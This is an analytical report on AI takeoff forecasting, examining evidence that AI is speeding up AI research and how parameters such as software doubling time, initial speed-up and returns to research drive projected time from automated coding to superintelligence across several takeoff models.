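Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that software progress has sped up by more than capabilities progress. Capabilities improve through both software and training computation, and METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. If each had supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because the total would go from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Cotra settles on a software speedup of 2 to 3 times.

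The next table applies this reasoning to METR's results. It assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The last column shows how much of an eightfold initial speed-up would still be to come. METR doesn't publish the last three columns.

| Analysis | Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Share of it from AI, as a multiple (u) | Speed-up still to come |
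|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 6.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 1.8× | 1.6× | 5.2× |
| Main analysis | 1.9× | 2.8× | 2.1× | 3.9× |
| Highest alternative | 2.9× | 4.8× | 2.7× | 2.9× |

In the main analysis, Forethought's 3-month doubling time would now be about 1.1 months. With that doubling time and an f of 8, the 20 doublings take 2.0 months. Removing the double counting raises this to 4.1 months, not far below the original 5.5.

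Some past accelerations don't need this correction. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024. AI assistance is very unlikely to have caused this, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was still writing only a few percent of the company's code at the start of 2025. If the acceleration came from better methods and lasts, τ should reflect it. The acceleration also means that progress was already fast by historical standards during METR's comparison period, which begins in March 2024.

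Double counting should be a small problem for Ho's range for τ, because most of the studies behind it use models from 2025 or earlier. It would be a serious problem for anyone who took τ from the steep recent fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss and then applied the full f.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers' productivity may have risen much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude was writing over 80% of it. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a gain of more than twofold. For instance, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard production function gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree.

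In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. By October, the average estimate in informal Slack polls was 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

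METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

A controlled experiment gives a smaller but more reliable number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster using a randomly assigned Claude model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 was already a capable assistant, so the gain over working without AI would be larger. However, making a script faster is an unusually well-defined research task.

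Anthropic's official estimates of its overall pace were more cautious than the polls. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). The central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its conclusion because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests.

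A twofold overall speed-up is compatible with a much larger gain in productivity. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This multiple grows over time, because faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, although numbers this rough could easily agree by chance.

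### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments support Ho's concern that some software gains depend on ever-larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such gains make up much of the measured progress. If so, progress would slow from its historical rate once computation stopped growing.

Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. They trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million parameters, and measured how much more computation the LSTM needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 operations. At a lower loss, which takes larger training runs to reach, it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grew simply because the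 runs were larger.

By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements to the transformer, including changes to how the model represents the position of words, they found that these had saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale. Multiplying the individual savings measured in the experiments gives a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, but the actual gain from the combination was only 7.9-fold.

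Trends extrapolated to a large 2023 training run of about 10^22 operations imply a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, and a further 3.7-fold gain from splitting computation better between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct between 2012 and 2023. A developer limited to 10^16 operations would have seen only about a 20-fold improvement over a decade, or a doubling every 28 months.

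Measured progress can be overstated even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same modern transformer every year, with more computation each time. It would appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM given enough computation to match it, but would show no improvement compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

Forethought's τ assumes that training efficiency grows fourfold a year. If a factor of 1.63 came from larger training runs, the remaining growth would be 2.5-fold, and the doubling time would rise from 6 months to 9.3. The doubling time measured in AI workers would rise from 3 months to 4.6, and the 20 doublings would take 8.5 months instead of 5.5. Faster estimates would change less, because 1.63 is a smaller part of the growth they assume. Removing it from Ho's estimate of tenfold growth a year lengthens the doubling time only from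 3.6 months to 4.6.

This is an illustration, and the true correction could be much smaller. Recent estimates mostly compare transformers with other transformers, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM shouldn't affect them much. Newer methods, such as reinforcement learning, may also work better at larger scales, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test any innovations introduced after 2023.

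They fitted the trends to training runs of 10^16 operations and upwards, then extrapolated them a long way, to a budget about a million times that of the smallest run. The two innovations still account for most of the gains if the difference between the designs' trends is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiples could change a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

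They ran no experiments on training data either, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated. Better data could account for some of the difference.

Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could still invent another design as good as the transformer, and a company that already trains with 10^26 operations would get the full benefit as soon as it adopted the design. But such a design would be hard to find, because researchers with plenty of ideas and few chips would have to rely heavily on small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse.

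### Would automated researchers run out of computation?

Forethought's model, including its 15× estimate, sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation to 1. The table repeats the calculation for lower elasticities, assuming that labour and computation are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Initial speed-up | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
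| 1 | 15× | None |
| 0.9 | 10× | 512× |
| 0.8 | 6.4× | 16× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |

A modest change in the elasticity moves f across most of Forethought's range and also affects how much the pace of software progress can rise afterwards. At an elasticity of 0.8, automation immediately raises the pace 6.4-fold, but further growth in the AI workforce could raise it by at most another factor of 2.5.

The data on AI companies don't settle which row is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gets opposite answers from two versions of the same model. When the authors count all research computation alike, labour substitutes for it easily. When they instead count how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, labour and computation are strong complements, which would put AI research near the bottom of the table or below it.

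People who expect a large speed-up argue that researchers waste much of their computation today. AI 2027's analysis accounts for limits on computation but still finds large gains from running smaller experiments, choosing them better and stopping failures sooner. These gains depend more on better judgement than on extra labour, so the estimated speed-up rises from 5× for a superhuman coder to 417× for an AI system that also has the research taste of the best humans.

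Anthropic's published experiments show how fast AI can work when tests take little compute. The company regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Using around $18,000 of computation, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as critics of small experiments would expect.

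METR's assessment offers some support for the optimists. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

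Anthropic can buy more chips or move existing ones into research, while software-only takeoff models assume a company can do neither. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs larger.

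Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If both inputs rose by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to 44%.

Tadepalli's argument is an inference from incentives, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research computation grew. Tadepalli also assumes that extra computation didn't become much more expensive as the company used more of it. Even so, the argument is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's acceleration as a preview of f. Suppose software at Anthropic now improves 2.8 times as fast as before because labour and computation both rose 2.8-fold. With the same increase in labour but no extra computation, it would improve only about 1.8 times as fast.

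If Anthropic's research computation hadn't grown, METR's result would make the bottom of Forethought's range for f hard to believe. The result would mean that AI had already doubled the pace of software progress while still unable to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. With Tadepalli's correction, an f of 2 remains possible, but it would mean that full automation adds very little to the help AI already gives.

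The first doubling after full automation could therefore take very different lengths of time even if everyone agreed on the historical record. With Forethought's 3-month doubling time and an elasticity of 1, it takes about 6 days. It takes about 10 weeks with an elasticity of 0.5 and a doubling time of 4.6 months, which is longer because some past gains came from larger training runs.

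## What do the larger takeoff models show?

The calculations so far used only a few inputs, and most held the supply of chips fixed. Larger models let computing power grow, divide research into separate skills, and must match AI's recent history. They often use the measured rate of software progress in more than one place, and some of its effects may cancel out. In the AI Futures Model, the most detailed of these, takeoff time depends most on how quickly AI systems gain research taste, which hardly anyone has measured.

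### Taste, experiments and computation

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the December 2025 version of the model, which has 33 parameters. The model splits AI research into coding, which covers building and running experiments, and research taste. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, explains in *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, that taste multiplies the value of experimental computation, so a project with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same amount.

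Kwa summarised the equations in a comment on the announcement. The feedback loop has five steps:

1. Coding labour and computation for experiments together determine how many experiments the project can run.
2. The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste, gives research effort.
3. Research effort raises software efficiency, following the same growth law as in the other models.
4. Software efficiency, multiplied by training computation, gives effective compute.
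5. More effective compute produces AI systems that can do more of the coding and have better taste.

The gains from adding coding labour level off quickly. Labour and computation are slight complements in the first step (the central elasticity of substitution is about 0.87), so computation limits even a project with unlimited coders. Lifland recalls that infinite coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. Better research taste has no such limit until it approaches the best taste possible, so he expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

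The model measures AI systems' taste relative to that of human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, who is about three standard deviations lower. An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. AI systems first replace the researchers with the worst taste, so the company's average improves slowly at first and faster later.

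Better taste alone can accelerate progress, with no extra chips or coders, if m is greater than β. The parameter m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β is the number of times cumulative research effort must double for software efficiency to double once. With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Doubling software efficiency therefore improves taste by 19% but takes 24% more cumulative research effort, so progress from taste alone slows.

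According to the announcement, this means that each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. At these settings, research speed doubles only once for every four doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of software efficiency takes just 5% longer than the last. That is about the same as in Forethought's model when r is 0.8. The ratio m/β corresponds to r, since progress accelerates in both models when the value is above 1. Here m/β is 0.79, compared with Forethought's central value of 1.2 for r. The two models' central cases are therefore on opposite sides of the threshold, although neither is far from it.

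### The results with Lifland's settings

Lifland gives wide ranges to these inputs. Progress accelerates from taste alone in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it accelerates at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. The table shows the model's projected time from an automated coder to superintelligence, and how Lifland adjusts the results for things the model leaves out.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own forecast |
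|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | About 2 years |

Lifland shortens the forecast mainly because the model doesn't let AI systems speed up chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Companies might also switch to research that needs less computation. The forecast still has a long tail, and Lifland told AXRP that the 80th percentile is probably around 10 years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is 1.5 years, according to Kwa.

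Many runs without acceleration from taste alone still reach superintelligence soon after the automated coder, because the company keeps getting more chips. The equations in Kwa's summary show how much the added chips matter. If coding labour is so plentiful that only computation limits the number of experiments, and there is no ceiling on software, then with Lifland's median settings progress keeps speeding up as long as software efficiency doubles less than about 13 times as often as physical computation does.

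If computation doubles every year, software progress can accelerate until it reaches 13 doublings a year, about four times Ho's best guess of 3.3 for the recent pace. If computation grows by only 25% a year, software progress stops accelerating at 4.3 doublings a year, only one more than the recent pace. This calculation is rough, and because m and β are close in value, a small error in either matters. Raising β by 10%, for example, lowers the 13 to 9. But the calculation explains why a model whose central case lacks a self-sustaining software explosion can still produce a takeoff of a few years.

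### Where the measured rate enters

One of the model's inputs is the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, which affects the starting pace, as τ does in the simpler models, but should also affect β. Lifland told AXRP that the simulation begins in about 2012 or 2015 and that the team sets β from the historical trajectory. For the same growth in research effort, a faster measured rate implies a lower β, as it implies a higher r in Forethought's model.

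There may be an offsetting effect through taste. To estimate m, the gain in taste per doubling of effective compute, the team starts with surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. It then estimates how quickly AI systems will cross that gap from how quickly they moved through the human range in other fields. This gives a gain per year, which has to be divided by the number of doublings per year to get m. If software improved faster than previously thought, AI systems needed more doublings to make the same gain, so m should be lower.

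The size of this offset to the fall in β depends on how much of the growth in effective compute came from software. The table's central case assumes that software and physical computation contributed equally. The table starts from Lifland's median settings, keeps the growth of research effort and computation fixed, and shows how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before. The figures are this report's calculations, not outputs of the full model.

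| Past software growth | If only β changes | If β and m both change |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 291% | 187% |
| Central case | 121% | 121% |
| Twice as fast | 78% | 97% |

Doubling the past growth rate makes progress accelerate in both columns, but only slightly when m also changes, because the ratio m/β then rises by a third instead of doubling. A modeller who re-measures software progress without changing m could therefore greatly overstate the effect on takeoff.

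A similar adjustment applies to the start of takeoff. The model predicts when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the tasks take people. The team estimates how the time horizon grew with effective compute and uses this to calculate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. If software efficiency grew faster in the past than assumed, the same improvement in time horizon took more effective compute, so an automated coder also needs more. Its arrival date should therefore change less than the new growth rate alone would suggest.

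### What the sensitivity analysis found

The project has published a basic sensitivity analysis. From its results, Kwa concluded that the time from automated coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to the research taste slope, which is how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. The 2024 software growth rate is on a longer list of inputs that could stretch takeoff to more than 6.5 years, compared with about five in the median run. The others on the list are:

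- how far beyond the best human researchers AI systems must go before they match top experts in every field
- how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the computation for experiments
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how good an automated coder's research taste is

The limit on what coding labour can achieve is on the list mainly because it is so uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times today's pace. The software growth rate is much better known, and its place on the list fits the earlier calculations, in which the measured rate changes takeoff time by a moderate factor unless it also pushes returns across the threshold.

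The ranking depends on ranges set mostly by judgement. Lifland said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI systems gain research taste as they become more capable. Kwa also questioned whether the model's formula works far above human level. Under that formula, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would find ideas about 50 times as good, and Kwa had no idea whether that was realistic. The developers replied that the ceiling on taste lowers such figures in practice, and that a survey with 12 responses supported the formula within the human range. The survey is thin support for the input with the most influence on takeoff time, and it did not cover AI systems that are better than every human.

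Some of Kwa's other doubts suggest that the model's projected takeoff may be too slow. The best researchers may contribute more than the model assumes, because they set the direction for everyone else. A superhuman researcher might also find ways to run experiments with less computation, but the team used human researchers to estimate how experiments limit research.

Later in 2026, Lifland raised both taste inputs after seeing preliminary results from an unpublished evaluation of research taste. The central slope rose from 2.1 to 2.3, and the best researchers' advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4 times. With nothing else changed, these two revisions would raise m by about 16%. Each doubling of research speed would then take 7% longer than the last instead of 20%, so modest changes to the taste estimates can move the central case most of the way to the threshold.

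### A later start makes takeoff longer

Some inputs change the length of takeoff only because they change when it starts. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than 4 when he changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. This was puzzling because the time horizon is supposed to matter only until the automated coder arrives.

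One of the developers suspected that the later start was responsible, because computation would be growing more slowly by then. To test this, they delayed the automated coder in different ways. When they made later doublings of the time horizon harder, the automated coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. When they instead slowed the current growth of the time horizon, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. Combining three changes delayed the automated coder until August 2040 and produced a takeoff of four years and three months.

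The developer added that these inputs could also affect takeoff by making coding automation more gradual, but guessed that the growth of computation mattered more. In METR's simplified version of the projected slowdown, the yearly growth of computation falls from a factor of 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. That decline is enough to explain why starting a decade later affects takeoff so much. It also means that slow software progress can lengthen takeoff in a second way, but only to the extent that it delays the automated coder.

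Early takeoffs are also faster because some inputs speed up research both before and after the automated coder arrives, and because the developers assumed that AI systems that gain coding ability quickly also tend to gain research taste quickly. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations.

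Kokotajlo isn't sure that a late start would mean a slow takeoff. If full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated an enormous number of chips by then. The first methods that work may also use computation very inefficiently, which would leave many easy improvements for AI researchers to find. The disagreement is partly about which quantity matters. Takeoff is slower in the simulations because the stock of chips grows more slowly, while Kokotajlo is thinking about how large the stock already is.

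New evidence in early 2026 changed the projected start of takeoff much more than its projected length. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier. The only changes to the takeoff inputs were minor and made Kokotajlo's forecast slightly faster.

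A later revision of the AI Futures Project's model made projected takeoff somewhat slower. The model had assumed that software improvements took effect without a delay for retraining. The revision explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, which reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. As in Ord's argument about minimum delays, this matters most in the simulations where takeoff would otherwise have been fastest.

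### Models that measure the distance in effective compute

Open Philanthropy's 2023 Full Takeoff Model works more like a journey. The distance is the increase in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them, and the speed is how fast effective compute grows. The speed depends on investment in chips and on progress in both hardware and software, and it rises as AI systems automate more research tasks. At a constant speed, the time in years would be

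T = ln G / (ln m + ln c)

where G is the required increase in effective compute, m is the yearly factor for software efficiency (not the taste parameter above) and c is the yearly factor for physical computation.

If the required increase is 10,000-fold and physical computation grows 2.6-fold a year, the near-term rate METR uses, takeoff would last 5.6 years if software efficiency grew 2× a year and 1.9 years if it grew 50× a year. The difference is threefold, compared with 5.6-fold in the models without hardware growth, because extra chips provide part of the increase in both cases. If AI systems also made software progress eight times as fast, the times would fall to 17 months and 3.4 months, a fivefold difference. Hardware growth therefore makes τ less important at first, but takeoff time becomes nearly proportional to τ again once software accounts for nearly all the growth. The 10,000-fold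 increase is only for illustration, and the ratios would be the same for any other.

In 2023, the Full Takeoff Model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040 under the settings chosen by its author, Tom Davidson. Computation and software both then grew faster than expected, and the model, updated with the new data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The change is in when AI reaches that level, not in how long takeoff lasts. The AI Futures Project also points out that neither Davidson nor the developers of Epoch AI's GATE claim that their model is a good guide to what happens after full automation.

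Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies Davidson's report, includes what it describes as a superficial sensitivity analysis of which inputs matter most. It puts more weight on a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. A second, more aggressive simulation changes only the computation needed to automate all tasks with 2022 methods, which helps set the distance in the formula. Epoch AI evidently considered this input worth testing separately, but that doesn't establish how its effect compares with that of the software growth rate.

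METR's model of the years before takeoff works in a similar way. Kwa, who built it, names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties. But every simulation starts with software efficiency growing 5× a year, so the sensitivity analysis can't show how much that growth rate matters.

A simple calculation suggests that the software growth rate has about as much effect as how readily capability gains turn into automation, one of the two inputs that METR found to matter most. Depending on that input, going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to rise by a factor of 4.5 to 67, which takes 7 to 20 months at METR's starting growth rates for software and computation. If the required increase is instead fixed at the midpoint of METR's range on a logarithmic scale, reducing software growth from 50× to 2× a year lengthens the time from 7 to 21 months.

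Even this comparison treats the two inputs as separate. One way Kwa suggests estimating the ease of automation is to count the tasks that AI systems start to automate each year. Because the count is per year, the estimate would have to change with the measured software rate, as the estimate of taste would.

### Years of human work

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland estimates the time between milestones without using effective compute. It takes the years that human researchers would need without AI and divides them by the speed-up from AI, which grows on the way to the next milestone.

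The figures in the last column of the table are this report's calculations. They use the central estimates and assume that the speed-up rises by a constant proportion for each year of human work completed.

| Gap | Years for humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5× rising to 25× | 4.8 months |
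| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25× rising to 250× | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× rising to 2,000× | 1.9 months |

The times add up to about 10 months, close to the published median of roughly a year. In the central case, 118 years of human research fit into that time. The estimate for the last gap is extremely uncertain. With the same speed-ups, 2.4 years of human work would take a day and a half, and a million years would take almost 1,700 years. That spread is far larger than any plausible error in the measured rate of software progress.

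The measured rate does affect the estimate of the first gap indirectly. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several reasons why a superhuman coder might not yet be a superhuman researcher. In one case (30% probability), the missing skills would take much more computation to train, and researchers would have to make software efficient enough to train them with existing chips. They guessed this would take people about five years. If software efficiency has been improving faster than they assumed, the same gain would take fewer years. In another case (also 30%), the obstacle is a scientific problem, such as how to learn from less data. They again guessed about five years, but a better estimate of τ wouldn't help much in predicting how long such a discovery would take.

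Lifland called the estimates of human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Surveys gave somewhat better support for the speed-ups, but few people have a basis for estimating how long unaided humans would take to turn a superintelligent AI researcher into a general superintelligence.

### The same authors, a different framework

The median forecast for the length of takeoff rose from about one year in April 2025 to about five years in December. The starting points differ slightly, because the April forecast starts from a superhuman coder and the December forecast from an automated coder, which is a weaker milestone. But according to the new model's announcement, the December forecast is still slower when both are measured from the same starting point, with a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April median.

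In the AI 2027 forecast, research speed rises from 5 to 2,000 times the human pace, which is nearly nine doublings, and each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 120% as long as the last if only taste improves. Nine doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first alone at the old ratio and 21 times as long at the new one. This 6.5-fold difference is slightly larger than the effect of Ho's whole range for τ in the simplest model. The actual forecast changed by less, partly because the new model allows the supply of chips to grow. For the same reason, the new model gives less weight to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

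Going further in the other direction would have changed much less. The new model can't produce a ratio below 50%, however quickly taste improves. At 50%, nine doublings together take twice as long as the first. Forethought's model has the same asymmetry.

The team attributes most of the change to its estimate of how quickly AI systems gain research taste. In the old forecast, the team inferred the returns to research from a guess about how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. In the new one, it based a less aggressive estimate of the growth of taste on AI's record in other fields. The new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find was fairly optimistic, so it doesn't explain the slowdown.

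Changes in model structure also moved their forecast for the start of takeoff. With central settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Only about one of those five years came from new parameter estimates. About two came from a smaller effect of AI assistance before coding is fully automated, one from slower growth in computation and labour, and one from including computation for experiments.

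Part of the change corrected a mistake in the old model for the start of takeoff, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. The model didn't account for faster researchers using up the easy improvements sooner. Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI system that could speed up today's research a million-fold but would make very little progress if software were already almost as efficient as it could be. The takeoff forecast avoided this error because it compared AI systems with people working at the same stage on the same remaining problems.

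Kokotajlo concluded from work of this kind that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about parameter values. He trusts the new model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive, and he doesn't expect much evidence on takeoff within a year. He wanted to think more about whether research could hit speed limits that extra computation can't remove, and whether the condition for a software explosion leaves something out.

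The history of the two forecasts mostly supports him, but the effects of model structure and evidence are hard to separate. The AI 2027 framework could not use data on how quickly AI systems move through the human range. The new framework can, and much of the slowdown came from using those data. METR's work is a partial counterexample, since Kwa removed research taste and time horizons from the model, cut the parameters from 33 to 8, and still predicted nearly complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s. But that agreement covers only the period before takeoff, because the simpler model leaves out the superhuman research taste that could make progress accelerate after full automation.

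## Which uncertainty accounts for most of the spread?

If superintelligence is 20 software doublings beyond full automation, the returns to research, r, account for most of the spread in projected takeoff times. If it is only 10 doublings away, the initial speed-up, f, contributes the most. The past doubling time, τ, isn't the largest contributor in either case if the three inputs are independent. They probably aren't, because researchers estimate r from the measured rate of software progress, and accounting for this dependence can make τ the largest contributor.

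### Dividing the variance

Forethought's formula, T = (τ / f) × S, contains only multiplication and division, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

ln T = ln τ − ln f + ln S

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and the minus sign makes no difference:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln τ) + Var(ln f) + Var(ln S)

With the returns to parallel work, p, fixed at 0.3 and no ceiling on software, S depends only on r and the number of doublings. The three terms therefore correspond to τ, f and r, with no remainder.

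Suppose each input is log-uniform, so that a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. The variance of its logarithm is then

(ln(highest / lowest))² / 12

Ho's range for τ is 5.6-fold, which gives a variance of 1.73² / 12, or 0.25. The range for f, from 2 to 32, is 16-fold and gives 2.77² / 12, or 0.64. For r, we need the variance of ln S, computed numerically over the range from 0.4 to 3.6. It is 0.40 for the nearer endpoint (10 doublings) and 2.0 for the farther one (20 doublings). The total variance is 1.29 for the nearer endpoint and 2.88 for the farther one.

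These shares are this report's calculations. The last two rows use a wider distribution for τ.

| Doublings to superintelligence | Distribution of τ | Share from τ | Share from f | Share from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Log-uniform | 19% | 50% | 31% |
| 20 | Log-uniform | 9% | 22% | 69% |
| 10 | Lognormal | 31% | 43% | 27% |
| 20 | Lognormal | 15% | 21% | 64% |

The log-uniform version uses 2.1 and 12 months as hard limits, although they mark only an 80% interval. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, allows values outside that range. Its middle 80% spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of ln τ is 1.73 / 2.56, or 0.68, and the variance is 0.46. This nearly doubles the variance due to τ, but τ still isn't the largest contributor at either distance. The variances of f and r stay the same because Forethought's simulation uses its own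 ranges for them as hard limits.

Because τ's share is only 9%, better measurements of τ alone would do little to narrow the projection. For 20 doublings with log-uniform inputs, one standard deviation of T is a factor of 5.5 in either direction. Learning τ exactly would reduce that factor to 5.1, learning f exactly to 4.5, and learning r exactly to 2.6.

### The lowest values of r

The 69% share for r depends heavily on the low end of its range. At r = 0.4, 20 doublings take 1,396 times as long as the first, compared with 101 times at r = 0.6. Only 18% of the draws fall between those two values. If the range started at 0.6, the variance of ln S would fall from 2.0 to 0.52, and r's share would fall to 37%. The initial speed-up would then contribute the most, at 45%, and τ would contribute 18%.

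It is unclear from the evidence whether such low values belong in the range. Chan and colleagues cite 90% intervals for r from Ho and Whitfill: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and using it alone would remove nearly all the very slow takeoffs. But these estimates come from a period when computation was growing quickly. When Ho and Whitfill held computation fixed, they calculated an r of 0.32, below the bottom of Forethought's range. Whether r accounts for most of the spread therefore depends largely on how much a modeller thinks fixed computation lowers it.

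Letting p vary across Forethought's range, from 0.15 to 0.6, makes r even more important and raises the variance of ln S for 20 doublings from 2.0 to about 3.0. The share from τ falls below 7%, and r and p together account for over three-quarters of the total. The contributions of r and p can't be separated cleanly, because p has no effect at r = 1 and opposite effects above and below that value.

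### Takeoffs that accelerate

In Forethought's model, whether progress speeds up after full automation depends only on r. When r is sampled from a log-uniform distribution, it starts above 1 in 58% of draws.

Within that 58%, r matters much less. The variance of ln S is only 0.03 for 10 doublings and 0.09 for 20, because the early doublings take most of the time. For 20 doublings, f accounts for 65% of the spread in takeoff time, τ for 25% and r for 9%. For 10 doublings, r accounts for just 3%. If takeoff accelerates, uncertainty about the starting pace therefore matters more than uncertainty about the exact value of r.

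The large contribution of r comes mostly from the other 42% of the draws, where r is below 1. For 20 doublings, about two-thirds of the variance due to r is the gap between the two groups, since a typical takeoff with r below 1 takes about ten times as long as one with r above 1. Nearly all the rest is variation among the slow takeoffs, which last anywhere from slightly longer than they would under constant progress to centuries. Differences among accelerating takeoffs contribute less than 3%.

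No combination of τ and f can make takeoff last more than five years unless r is below 1 (or falls below 1 as software nears its limits). The longest doubling time in Ho's range, measured in AI workers, is 6 months. Dividing it by the lowest f, 2, gives a first doubling of 3 months, and at r = 1, 20 doublings take 60 months. About 14% of all draws exceed five years, and all of them have an r below 1.

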